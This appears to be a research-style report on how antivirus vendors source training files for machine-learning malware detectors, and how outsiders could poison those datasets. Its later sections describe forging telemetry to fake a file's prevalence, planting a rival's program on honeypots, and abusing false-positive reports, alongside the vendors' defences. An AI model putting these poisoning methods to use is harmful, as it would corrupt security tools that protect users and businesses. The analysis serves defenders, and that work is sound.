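In a second experiment, the researchers wrapped the test program with a packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and restores it when it runs. Legitimate developers use packers too. Between 32 and 37 engines flagged the file. In the third experiment, the researchers packed WinRAR, a popular program for compressing files, in the same way, and between 31 and 40 engines flagged it. WinRAR is harmless, so the packing must have triggered the detections. Ford and colleagues had described almost the same situation with Notepad eighteen years before.

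The services ran the packed test programs 35% less often than the plain ones, and 85% of the antivirus companies and 57% of the sandboxes never ran the program inside the packed file. VirusTotal labelled the plain version a keylogger but did not give that label to the packed version, which contained the same keylogger.

These results matter for training because vendors and researchers often label files by counting how many engines detect them. Van Liebergen and colleagues treated a file as malicious if at least four engines detected it, and at least seven times that many detected the packed WinRAR. A vendor using the same rule would add this harmless program to its malware examples, and its detector might learn to treat features the program shares with other clean software as signs of malware.

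Engines that flag a file don't necessarily flag its indicators. On average, 27.5 engines flagged a test program, but only about three flagged the web address it contacted and about one flagged the domain. A company that received only the domain would have had much weaker evidence of a threat than one that received the program.

### Running a file is not training on it

The study measures redistribution. Its programs could not report whether a vendor later labeled them or selected them for training, so the 1,033 runs are weak evidence of how many planted files would end up in training data, or with what labels.

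The records also don't give a full count of the recipients, because they would omit any company that stored a program without running it or ran it on a machine with no internet connection. The study used only free services. Paid sandboxes usually run files privately, so they probably share fewer of them.

The programs' suspicious behaviour is a bigger limitation for PageFold. Vendors have more reason to pass on something that looks like a keylogger than a PDF converter, so PageFold would probably spread less through exchanges that select for threats than through VirusTotal's full feed.

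Galloway and colleagues advise researchers who build learned detectors to take data from threat-intelligence platforms, because a single antivirus company's collection may reflect that company's region and methods. The advice makes sense for accuracy, but some of those platforms accept files from anyone, and two of them produced almost three-quarters of the runs in the study. A more varied training set may also give outsiders more ways to get files into it.

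### The UltraAV test

A smaller experiment looked at what happens inside one antivirus product after a file appears on VirusTotal. For *Is your antivirus catching fresh threats — or just echoing VirusTotal?*, published in September 2025, Acohido interviewed Eddy Willems, an independent security specialist who had tested UltraAV. American users of Kaspersky's antivirus program had found themselves moved to UltraAV, which Willems had never heard of in more than three decades in the field. UltraAV uses scanning technology from Max Secure Software.

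Willems took real malware that UltraAV detected and changed one byte in each file. The altered files behaved as before but had new hashes, and UltraAV no longer detected them. Willems then made a second set by changing a different byte, put both sets on a computer running UltraAV, and scanned them every day. Willems also used a separate machine with no antivirus program to upload five files from the first set to VirusTotal.

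UltraAV detected three of the five uploaded files on the fourth day and the other two on the fifth. It detected none of the files Willems had kept off VirusTotal, although they worked the same way. Willems concluded that the product's detections depended on VirusTotal and not on the vendor's own research or the files' behaviour.

The test involved only five uploads and one product, but UltraAV detected every uploaded file and none of the withheld ones, so coincidence is unlikely. It is less clear what UltraAV's makers received. They may have downloaded and analysed the five files, which would have put the bytes into their corpus, or they may have copied a list of hashes that other engines had flagged. The second possibility fits the results well, because a product that recognises files by hash would miss them after a one-byte change and would have no hashes for the withheld copies.

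According to Willems, the vendor did not deny the finding and called it "actually a positive for consumers". For these five files that is fair, since customers gained protection against real malware. The danger is that one vendor will copy another's mistake, which this test did not examine because all its files were malicious. Kaspersky and Dr.Web had earlier used harmless files to test whether rivals would copy false detections.

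### How one file comes to look like several

Copied verdicts can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose one company's engine flags a harmless accounting program. A second company sees the detection on VirusTotal and adds its own. A third company, which requires two engines to agree, then adds one too. When an analyst at the first company later reviews the detection, they see that two competitors also flag the program and leave the detection in place. VirusTotal now shows three detections that all come from the same mistake.

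If each of three engines wrongly flags 2% of harmless files, and their mistakes are independent, all three will flag the same harmless file about 8 times in a million. If two of them copy the first, all three will flag the same 2% of harmless files, 2,500 times as many. A company that treats three detections as near-certain proof that a file is malicious then has no more evidence than one detection would provide.

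Companies rely on such counts. The antivirus company ESET (2011) noted that a laboratory might choose a file for closer analysis because more than one scanner had detected it. In a thesis on malware detection, Botacin (2021) found clusters of engines on VirusTotal that shared labels. Even without copying verdicts, engines can agree because they contain the same licensed technology. The 40 engines that flagged WinRAR therefore may not represent 40 separate judgements. Galloway and colleagues warn of an "illusion of consensus" and recommend considering these connections when deciding how many detections are enough.

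The same thing can happen with sightings of a file. A vendor might receive PageFold from VirusTotal's feed, then from a partner company, and then from an aggregator. The vendor stores only one copy, but if it treats the number of sources as a sign of how widely the program is used, a single upload will count three times. Submission counts can also mislead. Canto and colleagues describe a honeypot network that resubmitted each piece of malware to VirusTotal at least 30 times, just to track how the engines' verdicts changed.

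Related files are harder to recognise than identical ones. In the Georgia Tech experiments, every copy a program left behind had its own hash, and companies often lost the link between parent and copy when they passed files along. A vendor that received several copies from different sources could take them for separate discoveries. Comparing the files' structure might show that they were related, but not that they all came from one upload.

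Batchelder and Jia raised the problem in 2013, after crafted files turned up in a collection that the testing laboratory AV-Test used to evaluate antivirus products. They pointed out that sharing such files made them seem more valuable than they were and encouraged vendors to add useless detections. A vendor that wants a good test result has a reason to detect any file the testers might include, even one that no customer will ever encounter.

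Microsoft responded in part by asking companies that share samples to attest where they got them, and by changing its automatic rules to stop giving credit for detections. An attestation would let a vendor see that three deliveries of PageFold came from one anonymous upload, if every company along the way kept the record attached. Public services make the record harder to preserve, because anyone who has the file can upload it to another service, which will have no record of where it came from.

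## Files and telemetry from customers' machines

Antivirus programs on customers' computers send data, and sometimes copies of files, to the vendor without going through a multi-scanner or another company.

"Telemetry" often covers two data flows that have very different consequences for training. In a cloud lookup, the antivirus program sends the vendor a file's hash and some metadata, meaning facts about the file and the computer, and receives a verdict. In automatic sample submission, it sends the file itself. From a lookup, a vendor can learn that a customer's computer ran PageFold on Tuesday and where the customer downloaded it, but the vendor doesn't receive the program itself.

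AV-Comparatives' *Data transmission of consumer security products* (2023) covers 20 products as they stood in August 2022. Fifteen sent suspicious programs to the vendor, three did not, and the testers found no answer for the other two. One of the three, K7, sent hashes but no programs. Eight products let users opt out of sending files, while three others sent files without offering an opt-out.

### What makes Microsoft Defender send a file

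Microsoft Defender Antivirus, which comes with Windows, first tries to classify a file on the computer itself, using small learned models, behaviour monitoring and conventional detection rules. If these are inconclusive, it queries Microsoft's cloud service. The file's behaviour or the "mark of the web", a tag that Windows attaches to downloaded files, can trigger the query. According to Microsoft, the query can include the file's hashes, size and signer, the address it came from, the process that started it, and the computer's processor and security settings. The file sometimes stays closed until the verdict arrives, often within milliseconds, and sometimes opens while the analysis runs.

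If the metadata doesn't lead to a clear verdict, the cloud service can request the file. By default, Defender sends "safe samples" automatically and asks the user before sending anything likely to contain personal data. "Safe" means unlikely to contain personal information, so programs and scripts with endings such as .exe, .dll and .bat count as safe even though they can be malicious. Administrators can instead have Defender send every requested file or none, and on Windows they can also have it ask every time. Macros embedded in Word documents are sent only when Defender is set to send every requested file. Even with submission switched off, Defender sends metadata about its detections.

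These consent settings protect the privacy of honest customers. They don't hinder an attacker, who owns the computer and can agree to everything.

The default is common even where secrecy matters. A US defence rule, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Microsoft Defender AV must be configured to only send safe samples* (2022), requires this setting on unclassified systems and was still in the February 2026 version of the standard.

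It's unclear how often Defender sends files to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Windows Defender Antivirus cloud protection service* (2017) described metadata queries as occurring in "relatively rare cases" and requests for the file itself in "rarer cases still", but gave no numbers. When a file arrives, Microsoft can scan it, run it in a sandbox and analyse it with machine-learning models.

### Kaspersky Security Network

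Kaspersky's product for businesses, Kaspersky Endpoint Security, exchanges data with a cloud service called Kaspersky Security Network (KSN). Customers can choose whether to join KSN during the initial set-up. In standard mode, the program sends Kaspersky hashes, web addresses and details of digital signatures, and receives information about each file's reputation. Extended mode adds much more data, including whole files or parts of them. In version 12.5, extended mode is on by default for customers who join KSN, but they can switch it off.

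The Kaspersky data statement for version 11 gives two reasons for collecting files. Intruders could use the files to do harm, and the company wants to prevent false positives. For the second reason, it may collect files that it already trusts.

The second reason matters more for PageFold. Most automatically submitted files are sent because they look suspicious, which hurts an author who wants the file labeled "clean". A file that Kaspersky collected as trusted would arrive with a good reputation. The statement doesn't explain how a file becomes trusted or how often Kaspersky collects one, and a new program with a single user seems unlikely to qualify.

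Harmless files can also come to a vendor's attention through silent detections, in which a rule flags a file and the program reports it without alerting the user. At least 13 of the 20 products that AV-Comparatives examined used silent detections. They let the vendor check whether a rule is right before using it to block files on customers' computers.

Kaspersky offers a private version of KSN for organisations that can't let any data leave their network. They can use its reputation databases, which draw on other users' telemetry, without sending anything back.

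### Microsoft Defender for Endpoint

Large organisations often buy products that also help their own staff investigate attacks. One of these, Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, has two more ways of collecting files. The customer's analysts can request a file from any of the organisation's devices for deeper analysis, unless an administrator has turned this off. The product's automated investigations, which often start in response to an alert, can also collect suspicious files from the devices involved.

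Microsoft states that it treats all these samples as customer data and follows each organisation's choices about where and how long to store data. It keeps the product's telemetry in storage dedicated to each customer. Data stays available for 180 days, and Microsoft erases it within 180 days of the end of a contract. Microsoft's page on data storage doesn't cover training. If training kept customers' data separate too, a file planted on one company's network would have little chance of influencing a detector that everyone uses.

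### Who can become a source

Anyone who installs one of these products, including PageFold's author, becomes a possible source of files and telemetry. Unlike an uploader to VirusTotal, though, the author can't choose to send a file. Something about PageFold has to trigger the product to collect it, and a PDF converter that does nothing suspicious may never trigger collection.

Licences and device identifiers make large-scale abuse harder. All 20 products in the AV-Comparatives survey sent licence information and a unique machine identifier to the vendor. A vendor could notice that a single computer had produced a thousand odd files and give them less weight. An attacker could spread the files over many virtual machines, but a paid product may need a licence for each, while Defender costs nothing beyond Windows itself.

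Privacy rules can weaken this safeguard. Vendors told AV-Comparatives that they send licence data and usage statistics to separate systems so that nobody can link the two. If they also keep file submissions apart from licence records, they will find it harder to see that many files came from one customer. Kaspersky, by contrast, may collect activity reports that include the licence's identifier, according to its statement for version 11.

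Vendors can also limit how much they accept from one machine. VirusTotal publishes its daily quota, but Microsoft's sample submission page gives no comparable figure. A vendor has little reason to announce such a limit, because an attacker could then stay just below it.

### Prevalence and age

A vendor learns from lookups how many machines have a file (its prevalence) and how long ago the file first appeared (its age). Both are evidence about the file's reputation. A program that a million people have used for a year without trouble is probably harmless, while one that appeared this morning on three computers deserves more caution. Vendors can count files on a large scale. *A Large-Scale Study of File Prevalence* (Jonas, Herley and colleagues, 2011) used reports from 20.7 million Windows machines over 13 months.

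These signals also affect legitimate developers. In a 2014 post, Microsoft said developers often asked how to improve the cloud's assessment of their software.

Some systems also use information about which machines have a file. *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues) describes Polonium, which rates a file by how well maintained the machines that have it are. *Guilt by Association* (Tamersoy, Roundy and Chau) describes Aesop, which rates a file by the other files on the same machines, using file lists that Norton's customers contributed.

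All these methods rely on reports from computers that the vendor doesn't control. Suppose a vendor labels a file "clean" if no engine detects it and 50 customers' machines have had it for a month. The vendor already has a copy of PageFold from VirusTotal, but nobody except its author uses the program. Fake reports from 50 machines over a month would be enough to get it labeled "clean". That label is correct for PageFold, but similar reports could also get a "clean" label for malware that the engines don't detect yet.

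The fake telemetry changes the file's label without adding anything to the corpus. It could also cause a rival's accounting program to be labeled as malware, if the fake reports listed that program on machines full of malware.

A file's age is probably harder to fake than its prevalence, provided the vendor relies on its own records. A customer's computer can report any date, but it can't backdate the vendor's record of when its server received a query about the file. An attacker would have to get the file into those records early and wait for it to age.

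Some models learn directly from metadata. Symantec's patent *Systems and methods for identifying potentially malicious singleton files* describes training a classifier on information that identifies files. Microsoft also uses machine-learning models to check metadata in its cloud. If a vendor trained such a model on reports from customers' machines, false reports could poison it even if the files they described never existed.

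A vendor can search its telemetry for forged reports, as Microsoft has done. It could give less weight to machines with no history, and treat machines that all report the same rare files as suspicious. If 100 fake machines each report the same 1,000 variants of PageFold, every variant has a prevalence of 100, but the same 100 machines report them all. Li and colleagues, following Aesop, grouped two files as parts of one software package when at least 80% of the machines that had either file had both. By that measure, the 1,000 variants would look like a single program.

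### A file on one machine

The difference between a lookup and a submission matters most when a file exists on only one computer, as most do. Li and colleagues studied a year of reports on billions of program files from 100 million computers. In 2015, about 89% of the files existed on a single computer, up from 81% in 2012. At any given time the share was effectively 94%, because some files that later spread had so far appeared on only one computer.

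Li and colleagues found 80 harmless files of this kind for every malicious one. Harmless software can create files with new hashes in several ways. Microsoft's .NET software, for example, often compiles a program on each computer, and the result differs from machine to machine. Other programs embed the customer's licence key, which also gives each copy its own hash. An interrupted download can also look like a new file.

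If PageFold is only on its author's computer, the vendor learns from a lookup that one machine has an unknown file. The file's prevalence is one and its age is zero, so its reputation is almost uninformative. The vendor can't treat a file as malware just for being unknown, because it would block huge numbers of harmless programs. It could ask for a copy, but it can't do that for every such file. Its telemetry covers far more files than VirusTotal's feed, and Li and colleagues mention bandwidth and privacy as limits on what a vendor can collect. Their data included many files that had never been physically collected. So in most cases, the telemetry probably includes a record of a file like PageFold, but the corpus doesn't include the file itself.

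Low prevalence also makes a small amount of fake telemetry more effective. With the 2015 figures, one invented report from a second machine would have made PageFold more prevalent than 89% of all program files. A vendor that required hundreds of sightings would be much harder to fool, but it would have no useful reputation data on most files.

Vendors collect some of these files. Li and colleagues built and tested an experimental detector using labeled copies of 16 million harmless and 200,000 malicious files that had each appeared on only one machine. Symantec, which then owned Norton, may have obtained some copies from sources other than customers' machines. Even so, the collection is large enough to show that a file doesn't need many users to be useful for training.

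Before training, the researchers grouped harmless files by name, folder and size, and removed 91.8% of them because they closely resembled typical harmless files. They then put back three files from each group. Like grouping by structure, this could have removed most of a thousand PageFold variants if they had similar names and folders. Such a filter isn't a strong defence on its own, since anyone can rename a file, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

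The number of unique files on a machine is another clue. More than 94% of the computers had fewer than 100 unique files, so one with a thousand PageFold variants would stand out from most customers' machines. It would stand out less from a web developer's computer, where some tools generate thousands of unique program files.

### Test files that reached the vendors' sandboxes

Klein and Kotler (2017) confirmed by experiment that files from customers' machines can end up running in a vendor's laboratory. They presented the work at Black Hat, a security conference, as *The Adventures of AV and the Leaky Sandbox*. They wanted to know whether antivirus software could leak data from a company whose computers had no direct internet access, and were not studying poisoning.

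The researchers tested ten antivirus products in February and March 2017. In each test, a program on the protected computer created a second program that had a unique hash and carried a short piece of data. The second program then did something that antivirus software tends to find suspicious. If the product uploaded this second program and the vendor ran it in a sandbox with an internet connection, the program would send the data to the researchers' server.

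In the tests of Avira, ESET, Kaspersky and Comodo, data came back minutes to hours after upload. Some programs seemed to run again days or weeks later, which Klein and Kotler attributed to batch processing or to analysts examining them by hand. Those vendors must therefore have kept at least some of the files for a while.

The files sometimes reached more than one company's machines. A sandbox named ROGER-PC ran test programs from Comodo, Kaspersky and Avira, and some of Comodo's ran on machines with an internet address owned by ESET. Klein and Kotler suggest Comodo may have used another company's service to help evaluate unknown files.

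No data came back from the other six products. Their sandboxes may have had no internet connection, or the test programs may not have seemed suspicious enough to upload. For the four products that did return data, the experiment shows that a newly created file can get from a customer's machine to the vendor's sandbox without the user sending it. Like the Georgia Tech study, it used programs designed to look suspicious, and it provides no evidence about labelling or training.

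Avira, ESET and Comodo had fixed the leak by the end of May 2017. Kaspersky replied that home users could stop sending files to the sandbox and that companies could install its private network. The vendors needed to stop programs from sending data out of the sandbox, which they could do without giving up uploads. Klein and Kotler, for example, proposed blocking internet access for samples that had not come from the internet. Avira, ESET and Kaspersky were still sending suspicious programs from customers' machines in August 2022, according to AV-Comparatives, whose survey did not include Comodo. Kaspersky also offers a proxy that lets office computers without direct internet access query KSN and submit information to it.

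Klein and Kotler also suggested that an attacker could imitate the antivirus program and submit files directly to its server, but they did not try this. If it worked, the attacker would no longer need to make a file look suspicious, and a vendor would need a way to check that a submission came from a genuine copy of its product.

### How much of this material enters training

No public source shows how many customer files end up in a training set. Microsoft says on its page about Defender for Macs that it uses samples to improve the product's protection, which could mean training a model, writing a detection rule or simply blocking the file. It also says that machine-learning models analyse submitted files, but a model can score a file without learning from it. Kaspersky's stated purposes include improving its products and reducing false positives, both of which could involve training.

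For Defender for Cloud, which protects cloud services, Microsoft promises not to train AI models on customer data without consent, though it does use patterns seen across many customers to improve detection. Its page on sample submission includes no such promise, so it would be risky to assume that this one covers samples from Defender for Endpoint, even though Microsoft calls those customer data too.

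Customers have also had trouble finding out how Microsoft handles their files. In March 2023, under an event post by Trevor_Rusher on Microsoft's community site, a customer asked which types of files Defender sends, how long Microsoft keeps the files and whether engineers look at them. A Microsoft employee replied that there were too many questions for that format and suggested asking the company's account team, which the customer had already tried without success.

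## False-positive reports and honeypots

In a false-positive report, a developer or user points the vendor to a file that its product has flagged and claims that the file is harmless, so an outsider proposes both the file and its label. A file that reaches the vendor through VirusTotal, a partner company or a customer's machine usually comes with no statement from its author about what it is.

Nobody attests that the files in a honeypot are safe, and the operator of the decoy normally presumes that anything attackers put on it is malicious.

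### What happens to a report

VirusTotal can't correct a false positive, because it only collects other companies' verdicts. Its *False Positive Contacts* tells developers to contact each vendor whose engine flagged the file. Each vendor then decides for itself whether to change its verdict.

To report a false positive to Microsoft, the reporter signs in and uploads a file of up to 50 MB through the form *Submit a file for malware analysis*. On the form, the reporter answers the question "What do you believe this file is?" and says where they got the file and how the problem affects their business. Software scans the file at once, and an analyst later makes the final decision. Microsoft gives priority to files that could affect many computers and to enterprise customers with a support entitlement, so a report about a program with one user would probably wait. If the analyst agrees with the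 reporter, Microsoft removes the detection. Vendors typically do this through a signature update, according to *Security Software False Positives* (2026), a post on the blog text/plain by a Microsoft employee who works on Defender.

In *My companies app incorrectly detected as a trojan*, a frustrated developer, bffan44 (2025), suspected that analysts no longer check false-positive reports. This was only an impression, and it contradicts Microsoft's own description.

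The software company Elastic asks people who report a false positive for the file's hash, a link to it on VirusTotal, a company or program name and contact details, but not for the file itself. The file must already be on VirusTotal, so the report adds only the claim about its label. Elastic doesn't promise to act on every report, but says that reporters can expect an update within a month if it accepts the claim.

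In August 2026, a developer called jedikeeper (2026) complained in *False Positive*, a thread on Elastic's forum, that submitting the form had led to no action. An Elastic employee asked the company's malware team, which judged the program benign, marked it as such, and said the model would pick up the change when it was next trained, the following month. The employee then tried the latest version of the program, and Elastic's product still flagged it.

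Elastic keeps lists of known malicious and benign hashes alongside its model. Elastic's *Automating the Security Protections rapid response to malware* explains that the company can change these lists quickly but updates the model separately because that takes longer. Correcting a program's hash doesn't cover new versions of the program, so its developer needs the retrained model to treat similar files as harmless.

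Halcyon, which sells protection against ransomware, documents each step in how it handles false alerts. Its staff review alerts from customers' machines. When an alert turns out to be false, they can allow that exact file by its hash, or allow everything signed with the same certificate. They can then create a "known good" signature that also covers later versions. Finally, Halcyon adds such programs to its "training or testing bucket". Programs in the training bucket affect what the model learns, while those in the testing bucket would only show whether a new model still gets them wrong.

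| | Microsoft | Elastic | Halcyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the review | An uploaded file | A form with a hash and a VirusTotal link | An alert on a customer's machine |
| Who decides | An analyst, after an automatic scan | The malware team, in the 2026 case | The threat response team |
| Stated time | None | Within a month, if Elastic accepts the report | Review starts immediately |
| First change | Removal of the detection | Hash list | Hash allowlist |
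| Change to a training label | Inferred | Documented in one case | Documented as routine |

The inference about Microsoft is reasonable, because a vendor that kept the old label would train its next model to repeat a known mistake. In 2022, CrowdStrike described a similar practice in which its staff queued potential false positives for a new training corpus.

Other vendors differ in speed and in how much they leave to software. Avast asks reporters to allow at least a few business days and says customers should receive a correction within 24 hours of confirmation (*Submitting Suspected False Positives*). ClamAV, an antivirus engine maintained by Cisco, usually needs at least 48 hours to publish a change. Automation handles the "vast majority" of uploads, and Cisco keeps the files indefinitely (*Malware and False Positive Report FAQ*). Palo Alto Networks promises a manual review and asks the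 reporter to suggest a new verdict and briefly explain why the old one is wrong (*How To Report Incorrect WildFire Verdict*).

### What a poisoner could gain from a report

A false-positive report could help a poisoner get a file selected for training. A vendor has little reason to pick PageFold out of all the undetected files in VirusTotal's feed, but it has good reason to train on a harmless program that its current model flags as malware.

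PageFold couldn't be submitted as a false positive, because no engine flags it. The channel would suit a harmless program that looks suspicious. Human review offers limited protection against such a program, since the analyst would correctly find it harmless.

Some reviewers, such as the threat-intelligence company ReversingLabs, also research the software and its maker, so an attacker might need a believable company as well as a harmless program. But if ReversingLabs accepts a false-positive report, it also notifies the antivirus companies whose engines flagged the file, so one successful report could lead several vendors to reconsider their labels.

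The main obstacle to poisoning training data through false-positive reports is the number of reports needed. Malwarebytes reported in a 2018 post, *MachineLearning/Anomalous Detections and Explanation*, that one of its detection engines scanned more than 3 million different files a day and drew false-positive reports on 0.0001% of them, or about three a day. Matching the 0.06% share that Yang and colleagues planted for each target would take 6,000 files in a training set of ten million. At that rate, reports from all of the engine's users would take more than five years to reach that number. Larger vendors surely receive more reports, but thousands about similar programs from one developer would be hard to miss.

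The Malwarebytes engine is a special case because it learned only from goodware and flagged whatever looked different. The company added wrongly flagged programs to a "database of known good apps". It's unclear from the post whether that database also supplied the training files. If it did, each accepted false-positive report would have slightly widened the range of programs the model classified as normal.

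Vendors have also made bulk reporting harder. Elastic stopped accepting reports by email in June 2024, citing spam and submissions that ignored its guidelines (*Submitting False Positives*). WithSecure (2025) announced that it would close its open submission form at the end of 2025. People without a subscription to its main platform now need an account, which WithSecure creates after validating their customer information. OPSWAT limits each user to 40 reports a day but asks users with many related files to send them as one archive, so a user can still submit more than 40 files a day (*Report False Detection*).

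The same portals often also accept reports of malware that a vendor has missed. At the security company Monarx, analysts review the reported files by hand, and the company updates its classifiers if they confirm the claim. An attacker could try to have a rival's accounting program classified as malware this way, but would have to deceive the analyst. Reporting is easier to abuse where nobody reviews individual claims, as when spammers report their own messages to Gmail as legitimate mail.

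### How honeypots, spam traps and crawlers catch files

A honeypot can imitate a vulnerable machine or be a real one. *Nepenthes Honeypotsbased Botnet Detection* (Kumar, Sehgal and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that used Nepenthes, a program that imitates network services with known flaws. When an attacker tries to exploit one of these services, Nepenthes handles the attacker's code as a vulnerable machine would, downloads the file the code was meant to fetch, and submits it for analysis. In the paper's system, antivirus engines then scanned the file automatically.

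Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the decoy. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat anything that arrives on it as most likely malicious.

The same reasoning applies to a spam trap, which is an email address that no real person uses. Every message it receives is unsolicited, so any attachment is suspect. Files collected by a crawler, a program that visits websites and downloads files from them, are less suspect because a crawler can visit an official download page as well as a malicious site. In 2007, Telafici and Gryaznov listed honeypot and crawler collections among the growing sources of files at McAfee. They wrote that the volume of files had shifted the company's work from deep analysis to managing "huge numbers of largely uninteresting variants".

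### Many attacks, few different files

Honeypots record a lot of activity but catch few different files. *What are Attackers after on IoT Devices* covers decoys that imitated internet-connected devices. LevelBlue, a security company, ran honeypots in six countries. La Grew's *VirusTotal Result Comparisons for Honeypot Malware* uses files from one honeypot that automatically uploaded each new file to VirusTotal.

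| Honeypots | Period | Activity | Different files |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What are Attackers after on IoT Devices* (2021) | Three years | 22.6 million recorded hits | 236 |
| LevelBlue | Six months to May 2023 | More than 38,000 source addresses | More than 1,100 |
| La Grew | Summer of 2022 | About 10,600 VirusTotal results | 1,792 |

Many attackers only scan the honeypot or try passwords, so most hits are not repeat deliveries of a file. La Grew's figures come closer to separating duplicates from unique files. The 1,792 entries appear to be distinct files, which would mean about six results per file. Two classes of malicious script and key file accounted for 88% of the results.

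Kumar and colleagues list the eight files they caught most often. These files arrived 386 times in all, and McAfee's engine labeled all eight as a worm called Sdbot.

One botnet can supply most of the files a honeypot collects, because its infected machines attack automatically and leave the same files everywhere. One such operation adds its own key, labelled "mdrfckr", to the list of keys that a machine accepts for remote logins. According to OffSeq, one research network recorded this key being left from 12,913 different addresses in 2022. The operation was still active in 2026, when a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center linked it to 93 addresses seen by a single sensor. A vendor that removes duplicates keeps only one file from thousands of such deliveries.

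Larger honeypot networks find more malicious files. Munteanu, Suriyanarayanan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 16,000 different ones from one network, but VirusTotal received about that many new files every 25 minutes in late 2021. In *Fifteen Months in the Life of a Honeyfarm*, Munteanu, Saidi and colleagues (2023) found that no single honeypot collected more than 5% of the files that reached the network. An attacker who sent a file to one honeypot therefore could not be sure that other operators would receive it.

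### Getting a harmless file labelled malicious

Files in both channels start out under suspicion. In a false-positive report, the vendor's product has already flagged the file, and the reporter asks the vendor to reverse that verdict. A file caught by a honeypot is suspect because of how it arrived, and nobody argues that it is benign. Honeypot files also get less human attention, since software can collect, scan and store them without an analyst.

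As with malware repositories, this suspicion works against PageFold's author and helps an attacker who wants a detector to block a rival's accounting program. The attacker could leave copies of the program on honeypots and hope that operators label it malicious because of how it arrived.

Harmless files also turn up on honeypots. *Lessons Learned from the deployment of a high-interaction honeypot* (2007) reports 38 intrusions on a real machine. In one, the intruder first tried to download a large but harmless driver from a well-known website. A vendor that labelled every file on the machine as malware would have risked training its detector to block that driver.

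Vendors can catch many such mistakes by checking the file against a list of known clean programs, though an obscure program or a newly released version would be less likely to be on it. The attacker would also have trouble hiding many variants, since a thousand would have made up almost half of the samples LevelBlue collected in six months.

La Grew's honeypot caught mainly scripts, key files and programs for Linux, so a Windows accounting program would have looked out of place there. A vendor training a detector for Windows programs would have had little use for most of those files.

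When a honeypot's files are shared, recipients may no longer presume that they are hostile. La Grew's honeypot sent the files it collected to VirusTotal, where a subscriber may see each one as an ordinary upload and judge it by the engines' verdicts. Avast's engine flagged 1,273 of the 1,792 files, Microsoft's 533, Elastic's 74 and CrowdStrike's none. The honeypot's operator might therefore count a harmless program planted there as malware, while a vendor that received it through VirusTotal might count it as clean.

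## Where vendors get their clean files

PageFold's author needs a vendor to include the program among its clean examples, which are harder to collect than malicious ones. Vendors receive malware through honeypots, uploads and other companies' feeds without having to look for it. Harmless applications don't spread themselves across the internet, as *Recent Advances in Malware Detection* (2025) points out, so honeypots won't catch them. A vendor short of clean files therefore has a reason to accept an unfamiliar harmless program.

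### Why goodware is scarce

Clean files are scarce in research datasets. *Learning to Look Benign* (2026) reviewed existing collections of Windows files and found that most contain more malware than clean files. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) assembled 17,600 malicious files but only 8,600 clean ones. On customers' computers, by contrast, van Liebergen and colleagues found far more clean files than malicious ones.

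Most clean files have owners who may restrict copying, whereas malware authors don't enforce their copyright. A company's in-house payroll program is private, and copyright covers most software on sale. According to *A Research and Development Portfolio of GNN Centric Malware Detection* (2025), copying restrictions are the greatest obstacle for operating system files and programs in app stores, so researchers often publish features computed from such files instead of the files themselves.

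Harmless software also varies widely. Severi and colleagues mention custom programs, multiple versions of popular ones, and programs built with different compilers. *MLRan* (2025) adds that a good collection needs old programs as well as current ones. *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (2023) warns that harmless files from public sources have produced models that lack diversity and perform poorly on new malware.

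Antivirus companies have large private collections of clean files, an advantage over academic researchers, but these collections have gaps too. Boris Sharov, the head of Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company sometimes produced false positives because it was "unable to gather all the clean files in the world".

Scanning more files doesn't solve the problem either, because a clean result means only that the scanner found nothing. *MALET & Katalina* (Attigah and Igbe, 2026), a study of Mac programs, describes a sample linked to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The sample appeared on VirusTotal in September 2023, and no engine flagged it until December 2024. During those 15 months, anyone who took a lack of detections as proof that a file was clean would have counted it as goodware.

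### Who can add files, and who checks them

A fresh copy of an operating system is probably the safest source. Attigah and Igbe collected the programs from a new installation of macOS 12.6. Apple alone decides what goes into such a system, so PageFold's author would have to break into Apple to add anything. But these files have a lot in common. If most clean examples come from Apple or Microsoft, a detector may learn to recognise those companies' software rather than harmless software in general.

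Getting a file into the National Software Reference Library, which NIST runs mainly for forensic investigators, is almost as hard. According to NIST's *NSRL Frequently Asked Questions*, staff buy most of the software, guided by retailers' bestseller lists and requests from law enforcement. They also accept donations, but a new program has to be the packaged product a consumer would buy.

NIST publishes hashes of the files in its National Software Reference Library but not the files themselves, because of copyright and agreements with donors. A vendor can therefore use the library to identify files it already has, but not to obtain new ones. A match shows where a file came from but doesn't show that it is harmless. The library includes hacking tools, and NIST calls its files "known" rather than "known good".

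App stores are open to many more people. Anyone who registers as a developer can submit a program, and the store reviews it before listing it. PageFold would have a good chance of approval. Apple requires Mac programs distributed outside its store to pass notarization, an automated check for malware, but Attigah and Igbe found a password-stealing program that passed in July 2025. The program reached VirusTotal six weeks later, and Apple revoked the developer's certificate the same day.

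Download portals are another source. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) collected 37,124 harmless programs from PortableApps, Softonic, SourceForge and CNET. SourceForge lets any developer host an open-source project. The study counted a program as harmless only if no engine on VirusTotal flagged it, rather than relying on the portals' own checks.

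Almost anyone with an account can publish to package repositories, where programmers get ready-made components. The best known include PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Most packages contain source code rather than finished programs, so they are more useful for training detectors of malicious scripts. *Batten Down Your Packages*, a Google report (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), cites industry figures showing that the number of known malicious packages grew about fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025.

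Other people do much of the checking after a package is published. Since July 2026, PyPI has rejected new files for any release more than 14 days old, so someone who steals a developer's password can't tamper with an old version that people trust. Dependabot, which updates components automatically, now waits three days by default before proposing a new version. A vendor could also wait before labelling a package clean, which would give others time to find malware but wouldn't stop PageFold.

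Some vendors invite developers to submit their software. Kaspersky keeps an allowlist, a record of files or publishers that its product shouldn't block, and its *Allowlist Program* is open to customers, software developers and other vendors. In *Vendor application for whitelisting*, a thread on Kaspersky's forum, Haythem asked whether submitting a program for analysis would add it to the list. Another user answered that it wouldn't, and that the developer had to register first. At Avast, analysts review submitted programs for malicious or unwanted activity and move the ones they approve to a set of clean files.

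Microsoft refuses requests to add files to its list of known files, according to its *Software developer FAQ*. But it may quickly add a new program from a developer who signs programs consistently. Far less often, it adds the developer's certificate to a list of trusted publishers. Having a trusted certificate would help a poisoner more than approval of a single file, because the trust could extend to later programs that nobody has examined.

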